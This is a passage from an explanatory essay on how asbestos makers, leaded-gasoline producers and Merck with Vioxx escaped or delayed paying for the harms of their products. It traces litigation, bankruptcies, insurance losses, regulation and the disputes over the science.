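The decisive American research came from Irving Selikoff, a New York physician who studied members of an insulation workers' union. In 1964, Selikoff and two colleagues reported on 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven expected from ordinary death rates. A second study examined 1,522 union members and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and lung abnormalities in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. The Navy survey of the same trade had found almost no disease, largely because it was done too early for disease to show.

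Companies told their workers little. Bendix, which made brakes, took chest X-rays of employees and kept the results from them. In 1968, when Johns-Manville announced it would put a mild warning label on its bags of asbestos fibre, a Bendix manager asked the medical director for help with a "rebuttal to questions the employees might raise".

Asbestos manufacturers may not have needed an agreement to keep quiet about the dangers, because any company that warned its workers would have faced claims and demands for better ventilation. Historians and plaintiffs often describe the concealment as a conspiracy, and in 2009 an Illinois jury agreed, awarding damages against the successors of two brake makers, Bendix and Abex. The Illinois Appellate Court overturned the verdict. It found evidence that each company had hidden the dangers on its own initiative, but none that either had agreed with others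 to do so by the mid-1950s, the period that mattered in the case.

### Why early claims came to little

Employees of the manufacturers could rarely sue their employers. Workers' compensation pays injured employees limited benefits without requiring them to prove fault, and in exchange they normally give up the right to sue their employer. Lawyers did not begin to get around this restriction for asbestos workers until the 1970s.

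Insulation workers usually worked for contractors, so they were free to sue the manufacturers, but most states gave injured people only a year or two to file. Many courts counted that time from the first exposure. A man who began work in 1940 could lose his right to sue in 1942 over a disease that doctors could not detect until 1960. Even where the rule was more lenient, an employer who kept X-rays secret made lawsuits less likely, because workers don't sue over injuries they don't know about.

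The suits were also expensive. Each one needed scientific evidence that asbestos had caused the disease and an investigation to show which companies' products the worker had handled, perhaps thirty years earlier. Few lawyers would risk suing large corporations.

### What *Borel* changed

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors then found mesothelioma, and he died before the trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436. Discounted at 8% a year, damages of that size due in 1973 would have been worth about $4,600 in 1936, when he started work.

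The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. The Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must keep up with the science as an expert would, and must also test its own products. None of the defendants had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them. After this ruling, a company that declined to investigate a hazard could no longer count on ignorance as a defense. The court also required manufacturers to warn workers directly rather than leave it to the contractors who bought the insulation.

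Borel had worked with many brands of asbestos, and nobody could say which fibres had made him ill, so the ruling also let the jury infer that every defendant had caused some of the injury. Unless the companies could show how to divide the blame, each was liable for the whole amount. Two of them lost even though Borel had not been exposed to their products until after 1962 and 1966 respectively. The ruling sharply raised p in the expected penalty for every manufacturer whose product a sick worker could remember using.

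The jury found Borel partly negligent, but that did not defeat his claim, because he had not understood the danger. Cigarette companies argued much more successfully that their customers knew the risks.

### Claims, bankruptcies and trusts

By the mid-1980s, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants were filing hundreds of claims together and negotiating them as a group. Defendants often preferred to settle weak claims along with strong ones because fighting each one separately cost more.

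Johns-Manville, by then the Manville Corporation, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. An article that year in the AEI Journal on Government and Society traced the filing back to *Borel*. The company could still pay its ordinary bills. Its problem was the claims it expected, in numbers nobody could predict, from people who had inhaled its asbestos but were not yet ill (the 38 in every 100 in the cohort example).

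The bankruptcy stopped the lawsuits and eventually produced a trust, which paid claimants and could take up to 80% of the reorganized company's shares. Claimants had to go to the trust and could no longer sue the company. Congress later wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law, and many other defendants copied it. Trusts keep some money for people who fall ill later, but many have paid only a small fraction of what they agreed a claim was worth.

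After each bankruptcy, lawyers also looked for another company to sue. EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion* reports that the first wave of suits involved about 300 companies. By the end of 2002, according to RAND, about 730,000 people had brought claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations, in 75 of the government's 83 industry categories. At least 73 defendants had gone bankrupt by mid-2004, about half of them since 2000.

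Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Of that, $21 billion went to their own legal costs, $19 billion to claimants' lawyers and other expenses, and $30 billion, or 42%, to the claimants, an average of about $41,000 each. Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the resulting bankruptcies had also destroyed 52,000 to 60,000 jobs, and that the bankrupt companies' workers who had company retirement plans had lost about a quarter of the plans' value.

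A sum like $70 billion would surely have deterred the managers of the 1930s if they had expected their firms to pay it promptly. By the time the money was due, much of the burden had shifted to companies that had played a small part in exposing people to asbestos. RAND points out that such penalties don't deter much, because executives who see no connection between conduct and liability have no reason to behave differently.

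### The insurers' losses

Many of the bills went to insurers, on policies they had sold decades earlier. A typical liability policy of the late 1960s covered injuries that occurred while it was in force, no matter when the victim made a claim. Asbestos can go on damaging a lung for thirty years, so the injury has no single date, and insurers and manufacturers fought over which year's policy should pay. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a case about the manufacturer Keene, that any policy in force between the first exposure and the appearance of the disease could be required to pay. An insurer that had based its 1967 premium on ordinary accidents could therefore owe money for a mesothelioma that appeared in 1987.

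Lloyd's of London had insured many American companies and reinsured their insurers. Lloyd's was a market in which individual investors, known as Names, backed policies with their entire personal wealth. Groups of Names usually closed their accounts after three years by paying a later group to take over the remaining claims. As a result, people who joined in the 1980s became responsible for policies from the 1950s, in return for payments based on far fewer asbestos claims than eventually came. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992, and the losses ruined many Names. Asbestos was a major cause, though pollution claims, storms and industrial disasters also contributed. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

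From the mid-1980s, insurers wrote asbestos exclusions into new liability policies, as some have recently begun to do for AI. An exclusion gives a firm a strong reason to avoid a hazard, because the firm must pay any claims itself. But these exclusions came more than a decade after asbestos use had peaked. Insurers had based their premiums on past claims, and for a disease that takes 30 years to appear, past claims reflect how much people used the product a generation earlier.

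### Were the later claimants ill?

By the late 1990s, more than 90% of each year's new claimants did not have cancer. Many had scars that showed on an X-ray but did not affect their daily lives. Law firms had found many of these claimants through mass screenings near workplaces, and some defendants paid a few hundred dollars a claim without looking closely at the facts. Critics argued that this money should have gone to people who were seriously ill.

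The 90% figure overstates the problem because it includes asbestosis, which can disable or kill. The law also encouraged early claims. Once most states began counting the filing deadline from when an injury was discovered, a worker with a scarred lung had to file soon or risk losing the right to sue. In states that allowed only one claim per exposure, a worker who had already claimed could get nothing more for a later cancer. Some courts responded by creating inactive dockets, where healthy claimants could register and wait. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) noted that efforts to direct money to the sickest claimants increased after 2002.

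The critics were probably right that the money was badly divided, since the funds were limited and future cancer patients would need them. But their argument doesn't show that the industry as a whole paid too much for the harm it caused. RAND found no research comparing claimants' compensation with even their economic losses.

### Bans

American asbestos use fell steeply after 1973 without a general ban. Stricter workplace rules under a 1970 safety law, the fear of lawsuits and the arrival of substitutes all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. *Borel* was decided only in September 1973, so it can't have started the decline by itself.

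The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban almost all asbestos products in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban, ruling that the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Only the bans on new uses and on a few products survived. Britain decided to ban white asbestos (chrysotile) in 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999. By then about 3,000 people a year were dying of asbestos disease in Britain. The European Environment Agency cites a forecast that past exposure would cause 250,000 to 400,000 more cancers in western Europe over 35 years.

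In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining American uses of chrysotile, including filters in chlorine plants, gaskets and some vehicle brakes. In 2025 it asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the resulting lawsuits while it reconsidered parts of the rule, as Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025) reports, but it soon dropped the plan. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), both from the chemical industry and from unions and health groups that wanted a wider ban. The judges found that none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue, so they did not decide whether the rule was lawful.

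The ban therefore stands, and Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first under the main US chemicals law to survive an appeal. It does not cover the asbestos already in older buildings, so people who repair or demolish those buildings can still inhale it.

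## Why did buyers of leaded gasoline have no reason to stop?

Lead from gasoline reached everyone who lived near traffic and harmed young children most, whereas most people injured by asbestos had worked with it. Even a driver who knew about the harm had almost no reason to change fuels. In a city with a million cars, one driver who switches to unleaded pays the whole cost of switching but reduces the lead in the air by only about one millionth. The driver's own children gain almost nothing, because nearly all the lead they breathe comes from other people's cars. Smokers, by contrast, could protect themselves by quitting, so news about cancer could give them a reason to quit.

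### What the lead did for engines

An engine knocks when fuel in a cylinder ignites too early. Knocking wastes power and keeps designers from compressing the mixture of fuel and air more tightly, which would get more power out of each gallon. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound, stopped the knock. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained the additive.

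Refiners had other ways to raise octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knocking. But *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, a study for the EPA (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), found that every alternative cost more than lead at the margin.

Lead also corroded engines and exhaust systems, so drivers bore a little of the harm themselves, but somebody replacing a muffler had no way of knowing that the fuel was to blame. Many kept buying leaded fuel even for vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline to protect their pollution controls. A 1983 EPA survey found that drivers were putting leaded fuel into about 15.5% of these vehicles.

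### The poisonings of 1924

The first warning about leaded gasoline came in October 1922, before it went on sale, when William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the company whether it had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question very serious thought but had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

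GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. GM and its partners had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the terms gave Ethyl the right to approve draft reports. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters.

In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within days and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Men had also died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Workers at Deepwater called their plant "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects.

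The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines reported that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. The dean of Harvard Medical School and other critics objected that the tests were too short and used too few animals. Some cities and states banned leaded gasoline, as Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* notes.

The deaths came from concentrated tetraethyl lead, which the companies could handle more safely. But better factory ventilation would not reduce the lead in exhaust.

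### A conference and a short study

The companies suspended sales in May 1925, and later that month Cumming brought industry, labor and public health experts to Washington for a one-day conference. He told them that no federal law let his service act against the fuel even if they found it harmful, as Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed the harm.

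Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department, whom Ethyl was paying as a consultant, argued that 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. That is fair evidence against sudden poisoning at the pump, but very weak evidence against harm from lead building up in the body over years.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They studied 252 men, including garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, but no children. None of the men could have been around leaded gasoline for more than about three years. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban as long as proper regulations controlled the fuel. It also warned that longer exposure might lead to less obvious chronic disease, and said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service refused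 to pay for more research, and sales resumed in June.

Cumming had intended the experts to discuss alternatives too, but they hardly did. In October 1921 Midgley had driven a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the blend to fellow engineers. By April 1925 he and his boss, Charles Kettering, were telling the public that there was no known substitute for tetraethyl lead. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the historian Bill Kovarik describes a Commerce Department report listing other antiknock additives, mostly alcohol, that about two dozen countries routinely used. In government tests in 1933, a 20% alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded fuel.

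Alcohol might have lost to leaded gasoline anyway. Midgley estimated that making it from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, and a corn-belt blend of the 1930s failed partly because it cost dealers an extra penny to handle. But that penny was decisive only because the leaded brands didn't have to pay for the harm lead caused. Ethyl also refused to supply dealers who used alcohol in other fuels, until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940. In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticizing leaded gasoline, on the ground that it was entirely safe. Almost two decades later, the commission stopped cigarette makers from frightening each other's customers.

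### The Kehoe rule

In 1924 GM hired Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the hazards in its plants. At the conference he promised that if anybody showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away such a useful material on the basis of opinion. His principle that critics must prove harm before anyone restricts a product became known as the Kehoe rule.

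Kehoe's promise sounded reasonable in 1925, when the critics had little data. Its weakness was that the companies could keep selling the fuel while waiting for proof of harm. If the fuel was harmful, proof would take decades, and the public would absorb the damage in the meantime. Nobody could enforce the promise, and Kehoe never defined what would count as proof.

The companies behind leaded gasoline also paid for most of the research that might have given buyers a reason to stop. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed while serving as Ethyl's medical director. In the preface to one report, the laboratory's staff acknowledged that Ethyl had paid for the work. For about 40 years hardly anyone else studied whether leaded gasoline was harmful, and Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe limits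 for lead.

Kehoe mainly argued that lead is a natural part of the human body. In Dayton he compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that a certain amount must be harmless. When critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. But the villagers cooked and ate with pottery that contained lead. He also held that young children did not develop lead poisoning below 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL), so a child could have a lot of lead in their blood and still count as healthy.

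Researchers had shown the danger of cigarettes by comparing smokers with non-smokers. They had no unexposed group for a similar study of lead, because by mid-century everyone had absorbed some.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution by accident. He had worked out that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old by measuring isotopes in minerals, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He filtered the air and purified his chemicals, and eventually his lead measurements were some of the most reliable in the world. He also analyzed deep-ocean tuna, ancient mummies and Greenland ice to find out how much lead was in the environment before industry.

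In a 1965 article, Patterson argued that Kehoe's use of "normal" confused typical lead levels, which people happen to have now, with natural levels, which they had before humans contaminated their surroundings. He estimated that the typical American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. City air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic meter, more than 2,000 times the natural level of 0.0005.

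Kehoe reviewed the manuscript for the journal and recommended publication because he wanted Patterson to display his faults in public. The next year both men testified to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Muskie asked Kehoe whether other doctors agreed with him that lead did no harm below the level that caused outright poisoning. Kehoe answered that few people would be as certain as he was, but that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive.

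Patterson lost research funding over his position. He turned down money from Ethyl, and his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then ended. His measurements refuted the argument that typical lead levels were natural, but they couldn't show that lead had injured anybody. To show that, someone had to compare children with different amounts of lead in their bodies.

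### Baby teeth

Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, wanted to know whether lead had harmed children it had never made visibly ill. He collected baby teeth because teeth store lead for years, while a blood test mostly reflects recent exposure. According to The Pump Handle, his team recruited first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, between 1975 and 1978. More than 2,100 children handed in at least one tooth. The team then compared the 58 children who had the most lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, with the 100 who had the least.

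*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) reported that children with high lead levels scored significantly lower on an IQ test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the team checked explained the differences. Teachers rated the high-lead group significantly worse on nine of 11 kinds of classroom behavior. Needleman and Gee put the gap in average IQ at five points.

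A study like this can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, and it used only 158 of the children. The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticized it in a journal and then before the EPA, which reviewed the work and upheld the findings. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, who had both testified as experts for the tetraethyl lead industry, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A profile by Liza Gross, printed with Needleman (2008), *The Case of Deborah Rice*, reports that the lawyer who filed the complaint came from a firm with links to Ethyl. After a two-day hearing at the University of Pittsburgh, a committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

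Needleman wrote or co-wrote several of the standard histories of leaded gasoline, so they give one side of the story. But later research supports him on the science. In 2005, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled data from seven groups of children and found IQ losses even in those whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, with no sign of a safe threshold.

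### Five points of IQ

Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, notes that researchers often describe such losses as clinically insignificant, which may be true of one child but misleading about a country. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Suppose lead takes five points from each of 10 million children. A child who would have scored 104 scores 99, and no parent or doctor can notice, because scores can easily vary by that much from one test to the next. The change shows up at the two ends of the scale:

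| | Without lead | With lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 100 | 95 |
| Children below 70 | 228,000 | 478,000 |
| Children above 130 | 228,000 | 98,000 |

The number of children with an IQ below 70, a common marker of intellectual disability, more than doubles, and the number of exceptionally gifted children falls by more than half.

None of these children would have a good case in court. Lead pushed 250,000 of the 478,000 children with IQs below 70 under that threshold, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is 52%, barely enough for a court that requires more than 50%. But children also absorbed lead from paint and food cans. If gasoline accounted for three of the five IQ points lost, removing lead from gasoline alone would have kept only 35% of the 478,000 above 70. The plaintiffs would also have to show which company made the lead, since Ethyl, DuPont and at least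 two other firms supplied the industry. Most of the 10 million children would have no disability to show a jury.

### Why the lead came out

Lead also damages catalytic converters, and this did more to start its removal from gasoline than any medical finding. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and carmakers planned to meet the limits with converters. These use platinum to break down pollutants such as carbon monoxide, and lead ruins the platinum. GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline but sold Ethyl in 1962, now needed the lead removed. The EPA required fuel suppliers to provide unleaded gasoline for the new cars.

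Older cars would have gone on burning leaded fuel for years, so the EPA also wrote a rule to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting it as new employees, partly because nobody else was available. They also wanted the rule in place in case somebody invented a pollution control that could tolerate lead. The rule came out in December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo. A full-page newspaper advertisement warned that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Witnesses said as many as 50 refineries might close, and one small, old refinery did.

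Ethyl and DuPont sued. Three appeals judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976, reasoning that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act before harm occurred. The decision overturned the Kehoe rule for lead in gasoline.

Needleman's tooth study came three years later, so it can't have caused the first cuts. Lead happened to destroy catalytic converters, which carmakers needed, and it's hard to say whether the health evidence would have been enough to protect children without that coincidence. Even the federal health department opposed the 1973 rule, and the courts nearly overturned it.

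The 1973 program aimed to cut the average lead content of gasoline at large refineries to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1980. In 1982 the EPA changed the limit to 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded fuel. It then found that drivers were using much more lead than it had forecast, because so many put leaded gasoline into cars built for unleaded. The agency therefore announced a limit of 0.50 grams from July 1985 and 0.10 from January 1986 (EPA, 1985, *EPA Sets New Limits on Lead in Gasoline*).

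The EPA expected its new limits on lead in gasoline to prevent almost a million cases of blood lead above 25 µg/dL and to save about $6 billion by 1992 in the costs of vehicle maintenance, other pollution, medical care and rehabilitation. It chose not to rely on new evidence that lead raises men's blood pressure, because other scientists had not had time to review it. When the EPA later reviewed 15 of its cost-benefit analyses, it found that the one on leaded gasoline had produced the largest increase in net benefits, $6.7 billion, by supporting a much stricter standard.

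The EPA also proposed letting refineries that cut lead early save the unused allowance for later. That gave them a financial reason to use less lead than the law permitted, although the value of an allowance depended on refining costs, not on the damage to children.

### The fall in blood lead

Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Children's blood lead averaged 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans and house paint, so gasoline does not explain the whole decline. But Bridbord and Hanson point out that blood lead fell along with gasoline lead on six continents.

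The decline also made the harm easier to study. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a survey from 1976 to 1980 found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, compared with an estimated preindustrial level of 0.016 µg/dL. Researchers could hardly measure the effect of the first few micrograms until some children had less lead than that. Lead turned out to do more harm per microgram at these low levels. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites an estimate that a child loses 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and another 2.5 between 10 and 30.

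The United States finished phasing out leaded gasoline for cars in 1995, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded gasoline had lowered the combined IQ of Americans then living by about 824 million points. That is about 2.6 points per person. They also calculated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had childhood blood lead above the official level of concern for their time. Nobody tested most of these people, so the totals depend on reconstructed exposures, but even half the estimated loss would be enormous.

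### Who paid for it

The price of leaded gasoline did not reflect its harm to children, because drivers had no reason to account for that harm and the children were third parties to the sale. In Bridbord and Hanson's account of the phase-out, the courts' role was to uphold a regulation, and damages awards played no part. The regulation reduced future exposure but did not make producers pay for the lead that children had already absorbed.

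The producers could not have come close to paying full damages in any case. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the fall in blood lead is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year in the United States.

Needleman recalled asking a DuPont representative, after a good deal of wine at dinner, why a company with so many excellent chemists had not developed a safer additive. The man replied that DuPont's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on the research. This is only Needleman's recollection, but the reasoning fits a company that expected to pay for the research and not for the harm lead caused.

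Drivers switched once governments changed the price. In 1986, Germany used taxes to make unleaded gasoline cheaper than leaded. New cars that required unleaded also helped, and by 1995 it had more than 80% of the German market, compared with less than 30% in France.

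## How did Vioxx stay on sale for five years?

Patients who took Vioxx risked heart attacks themselves, so they had a much stronger reason to stop than drivers who bought leaded gasoline. Merck also tested the drug far more thoroughly than anyone had tested leaded gasoline, running 60 clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Yet Vioxx stayed on the market until September 2004, even though it had been public knowledge for four and a half years that a large trial had found more heart attacks among patients taking it.

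### A painkiller that spared the stomach

Aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers that relieve arthritis but can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that each year such complications killed 16,500 Americans and put more than 100,000 in hospital.

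The older drugs work by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX. In the early 1990s scientists found that it has two forms. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2 produces pain and inflammation. Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) blocks only COX-2, so it ought to relieve pain without harming the stomach.

Both forms also affect blood clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clots, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which prevents them. Older painkillers reduce both substances, but Vioxx reduces only prostacyclin, which could tip the balance toward clots. A clot in a heart artery causes a heart attack.

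Merck saw signs of this imbalance before the drug went on sale. *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & “ERISA” Litigation* (Chesler, 2015), a federal judge's ruling on an investors' lawsuit, sets out the history. In 1997 a two-week trial showed that older adults on Vioxx had less of prostacyclin's by-products in their urine but the usual amount of thromboxane's. Garret FitzGerald, the pharmacologist who led the trial as a Merck consultant, suggested that this might cause clots in susceptible people. The next year Merck's outside scientific advisers told the company to pursue the question, but also urged it to get the drug to patients as soon as feasible because stomach bleeding was killing people.

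That was reasonable advice. A change in urine did not prove that Vioxx caused heart attacks, and Merck's trials had not yet shown any extra heart attacks. Chesler ruled that no reasonable jury could find fraud in what Merck said about Vioxx before March 2000.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to prove that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx patients took 50 milligrams a day, twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well.

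Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, later took fuller figures on clotting from the FDA's files. Together with the stomach results and the final count of heart attacks, they give this picture:

| Patients with | Vioxx (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event | 56 | 121 |
| A severe one | 16 | 37 |
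| A serious clotting event, including heart attacks and strokes | 45 | 20 |
| A heart attack | 20 | 4 |

The Vioxx group had 21 fewer severe stomach events and 25 more serious clotting events. About 0.2% of patients in each group died of cardiovascular causes.

Merck's scientists first saw the results on March 9, 2000. That day Edward Scolnick, the head of research, wrote in an email that the effect was "mechanism based as we worried it was". But VIGOR had no placebo group, so Merck could not tell from the trial whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as low-dose aspirin does. An early draft of Merck's press release said the cause was unclear. A later draft said the company believed naproxen was protecting the heart, and the version it issued on March 27 did not mention that Vioxx might be harmful.

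The naproxen explanation had some support. Mukherjee and colleagues note that naproxen stops platelets from clumping about as well as low-dose aspirin, and that a related drug had cut heart attacks by 70% in one trial. To explain a fivefold difference on its own, however, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Carlo Patrono, another Merck consultant, told the company in March 2000 that an effect that large would be implausible even for aspirin. But the trial had only 24 heart attacks, so the true difference could have been much smaller. At the low end of the statistical range, naproxen would have had to prevent only about 40% of heart attacks. A third consultant, John Oates, thought both explanations might be partly right.

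The dispute hardly mattered to a patient choosing between Vioxx and naproxen, because patients had more heart attacks on Vioxx whichever explanation was right. But Merck had a lot at stake, since the naproxen explanation implied that Vioxx was as safe for the heart as most other painkillers, or as taking nothing.

### Three missing heart attacks

Bombardier and colleagues published VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. They reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, and described the difference as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with Vioxx. They also reported that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin for existing heart or artery disease but were not. Among the other patients, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant.

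Five years later, the journal's editors disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. A memo from July 2000 showed that at least two authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before Merck's team first submitted it.

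Adding the three cases raises the relative risk (the rate with Vioxx divided by the rate with naproxen) from 4.25 to 5. The cases have a larger effect on the reassuring claim about aspirin, because all three patients were in the group that did not need aspirin. The relative risk in that group rises from 2.25 to 3. A relative risk of 3 is still not quite statistically significant there, but Curfman and colleagues called it misleading to suggest that the risk differed between the two groups.

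According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. But the cut-off for heart attacks was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the trial counted the drug's benefit for longer than its possible harm. Merck did report the three cases to the FDA in August 2000, according to a timeline in CMAJ, and the FDA posted a review with the correct total in February 2001. That made the complete figure public 11 weeks after the article appeared, though doctors are much more likely to read a leading journal than the FDA's website.

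### The trial that Merck canceled

In August 2001, Mukherjee and two other cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic published their reanalysis. They calculated that VIGOR patients on Vioxx had 2.38 times the risk of a serious clotting event. VIGOR had no placebo group, so they compared its patients with 23,407 untreated participants from four aspirin trials. The untreated participants had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52% a year, compared with 0.74% for VIGOR patients on Vioxx.

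The borrowed comparison is weak because rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart attacks, as the cardiologists acknowledged. By the same method, the rival drug Celebrex looked slightly worse than Vioxx, although its own large trial had found no significant difference from older painkillers. The cardiologists concluded that a trial designed to measure heart risk was "mandatory" because so many people were taking these drugs. Americans had filled more than 100 million prescriptions for the two drugs in the year to July 2000.

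Scolnick had privately reached the same view. In April 2000 he told colleagues that they would not know for sure what was going on until a large study compared Vioxx with Tylenol. In January 2001 he wrote to Merck's chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen explained the whole difference. In December 2000, he had said publicly that the results were "unambiguously" due to fewer events with naproxen.

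The FDA sent Merck a warning letter in September 2001, objecting that the company's promotion presented the naproxen explanation without disclosing that it was hypothetical or that Vioxx might cause clots. Three weeks later Scolnick told *The New York Times* that both explanations were possible but naproxen's protection was more likely.

In December 2001 Merck told about 300 securities analysts that it would run a large trial of heart risk, but it canceled the plan in March 2002. Company scientists had objected that the patients would already be at high risk of heart attacks, and that all of them would be taking aspirin, which would make it impossible to test FitzGerald's idea. Both are real drawbacks of that design, but Merck pooled data from three trials it was running for other purposes instead of designing a better trial of heart risk.

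The Vioxx label included VIGOR's heart findings from April 2002, but Merck said when announcing the change that their significance was unknown. In the same announcement, Merck reported that the FDA had approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, the disease the VIGOR patients had.

Two studies of medical records then pointed to a risk. One, funded by Merck, covered more than 50,000 older Americans and found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with Celebrex. The other, funded by the FDA, used records from the California health plan Kaiser Permanente. Its final version covered 1.4 million people and estimated that the risk of serious heart disease was about 1.5 times as high with ordinary doses of Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 3.6 times as high with high doses. It found no sign that naproxen protected the heart. Merck answered both studies by pointing out that randomized trials are more reliable,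 which is true because doctors may prescribe different drugs to patients who already differ in health. But Merck was the company best placed to run a randomized trial that would settle the matter, and it had decided not to. Robert Kehoe had defended leaded gasoline in a similar way, by asking for proof that hardly anyone outside the industry could supply.

### APPROVe

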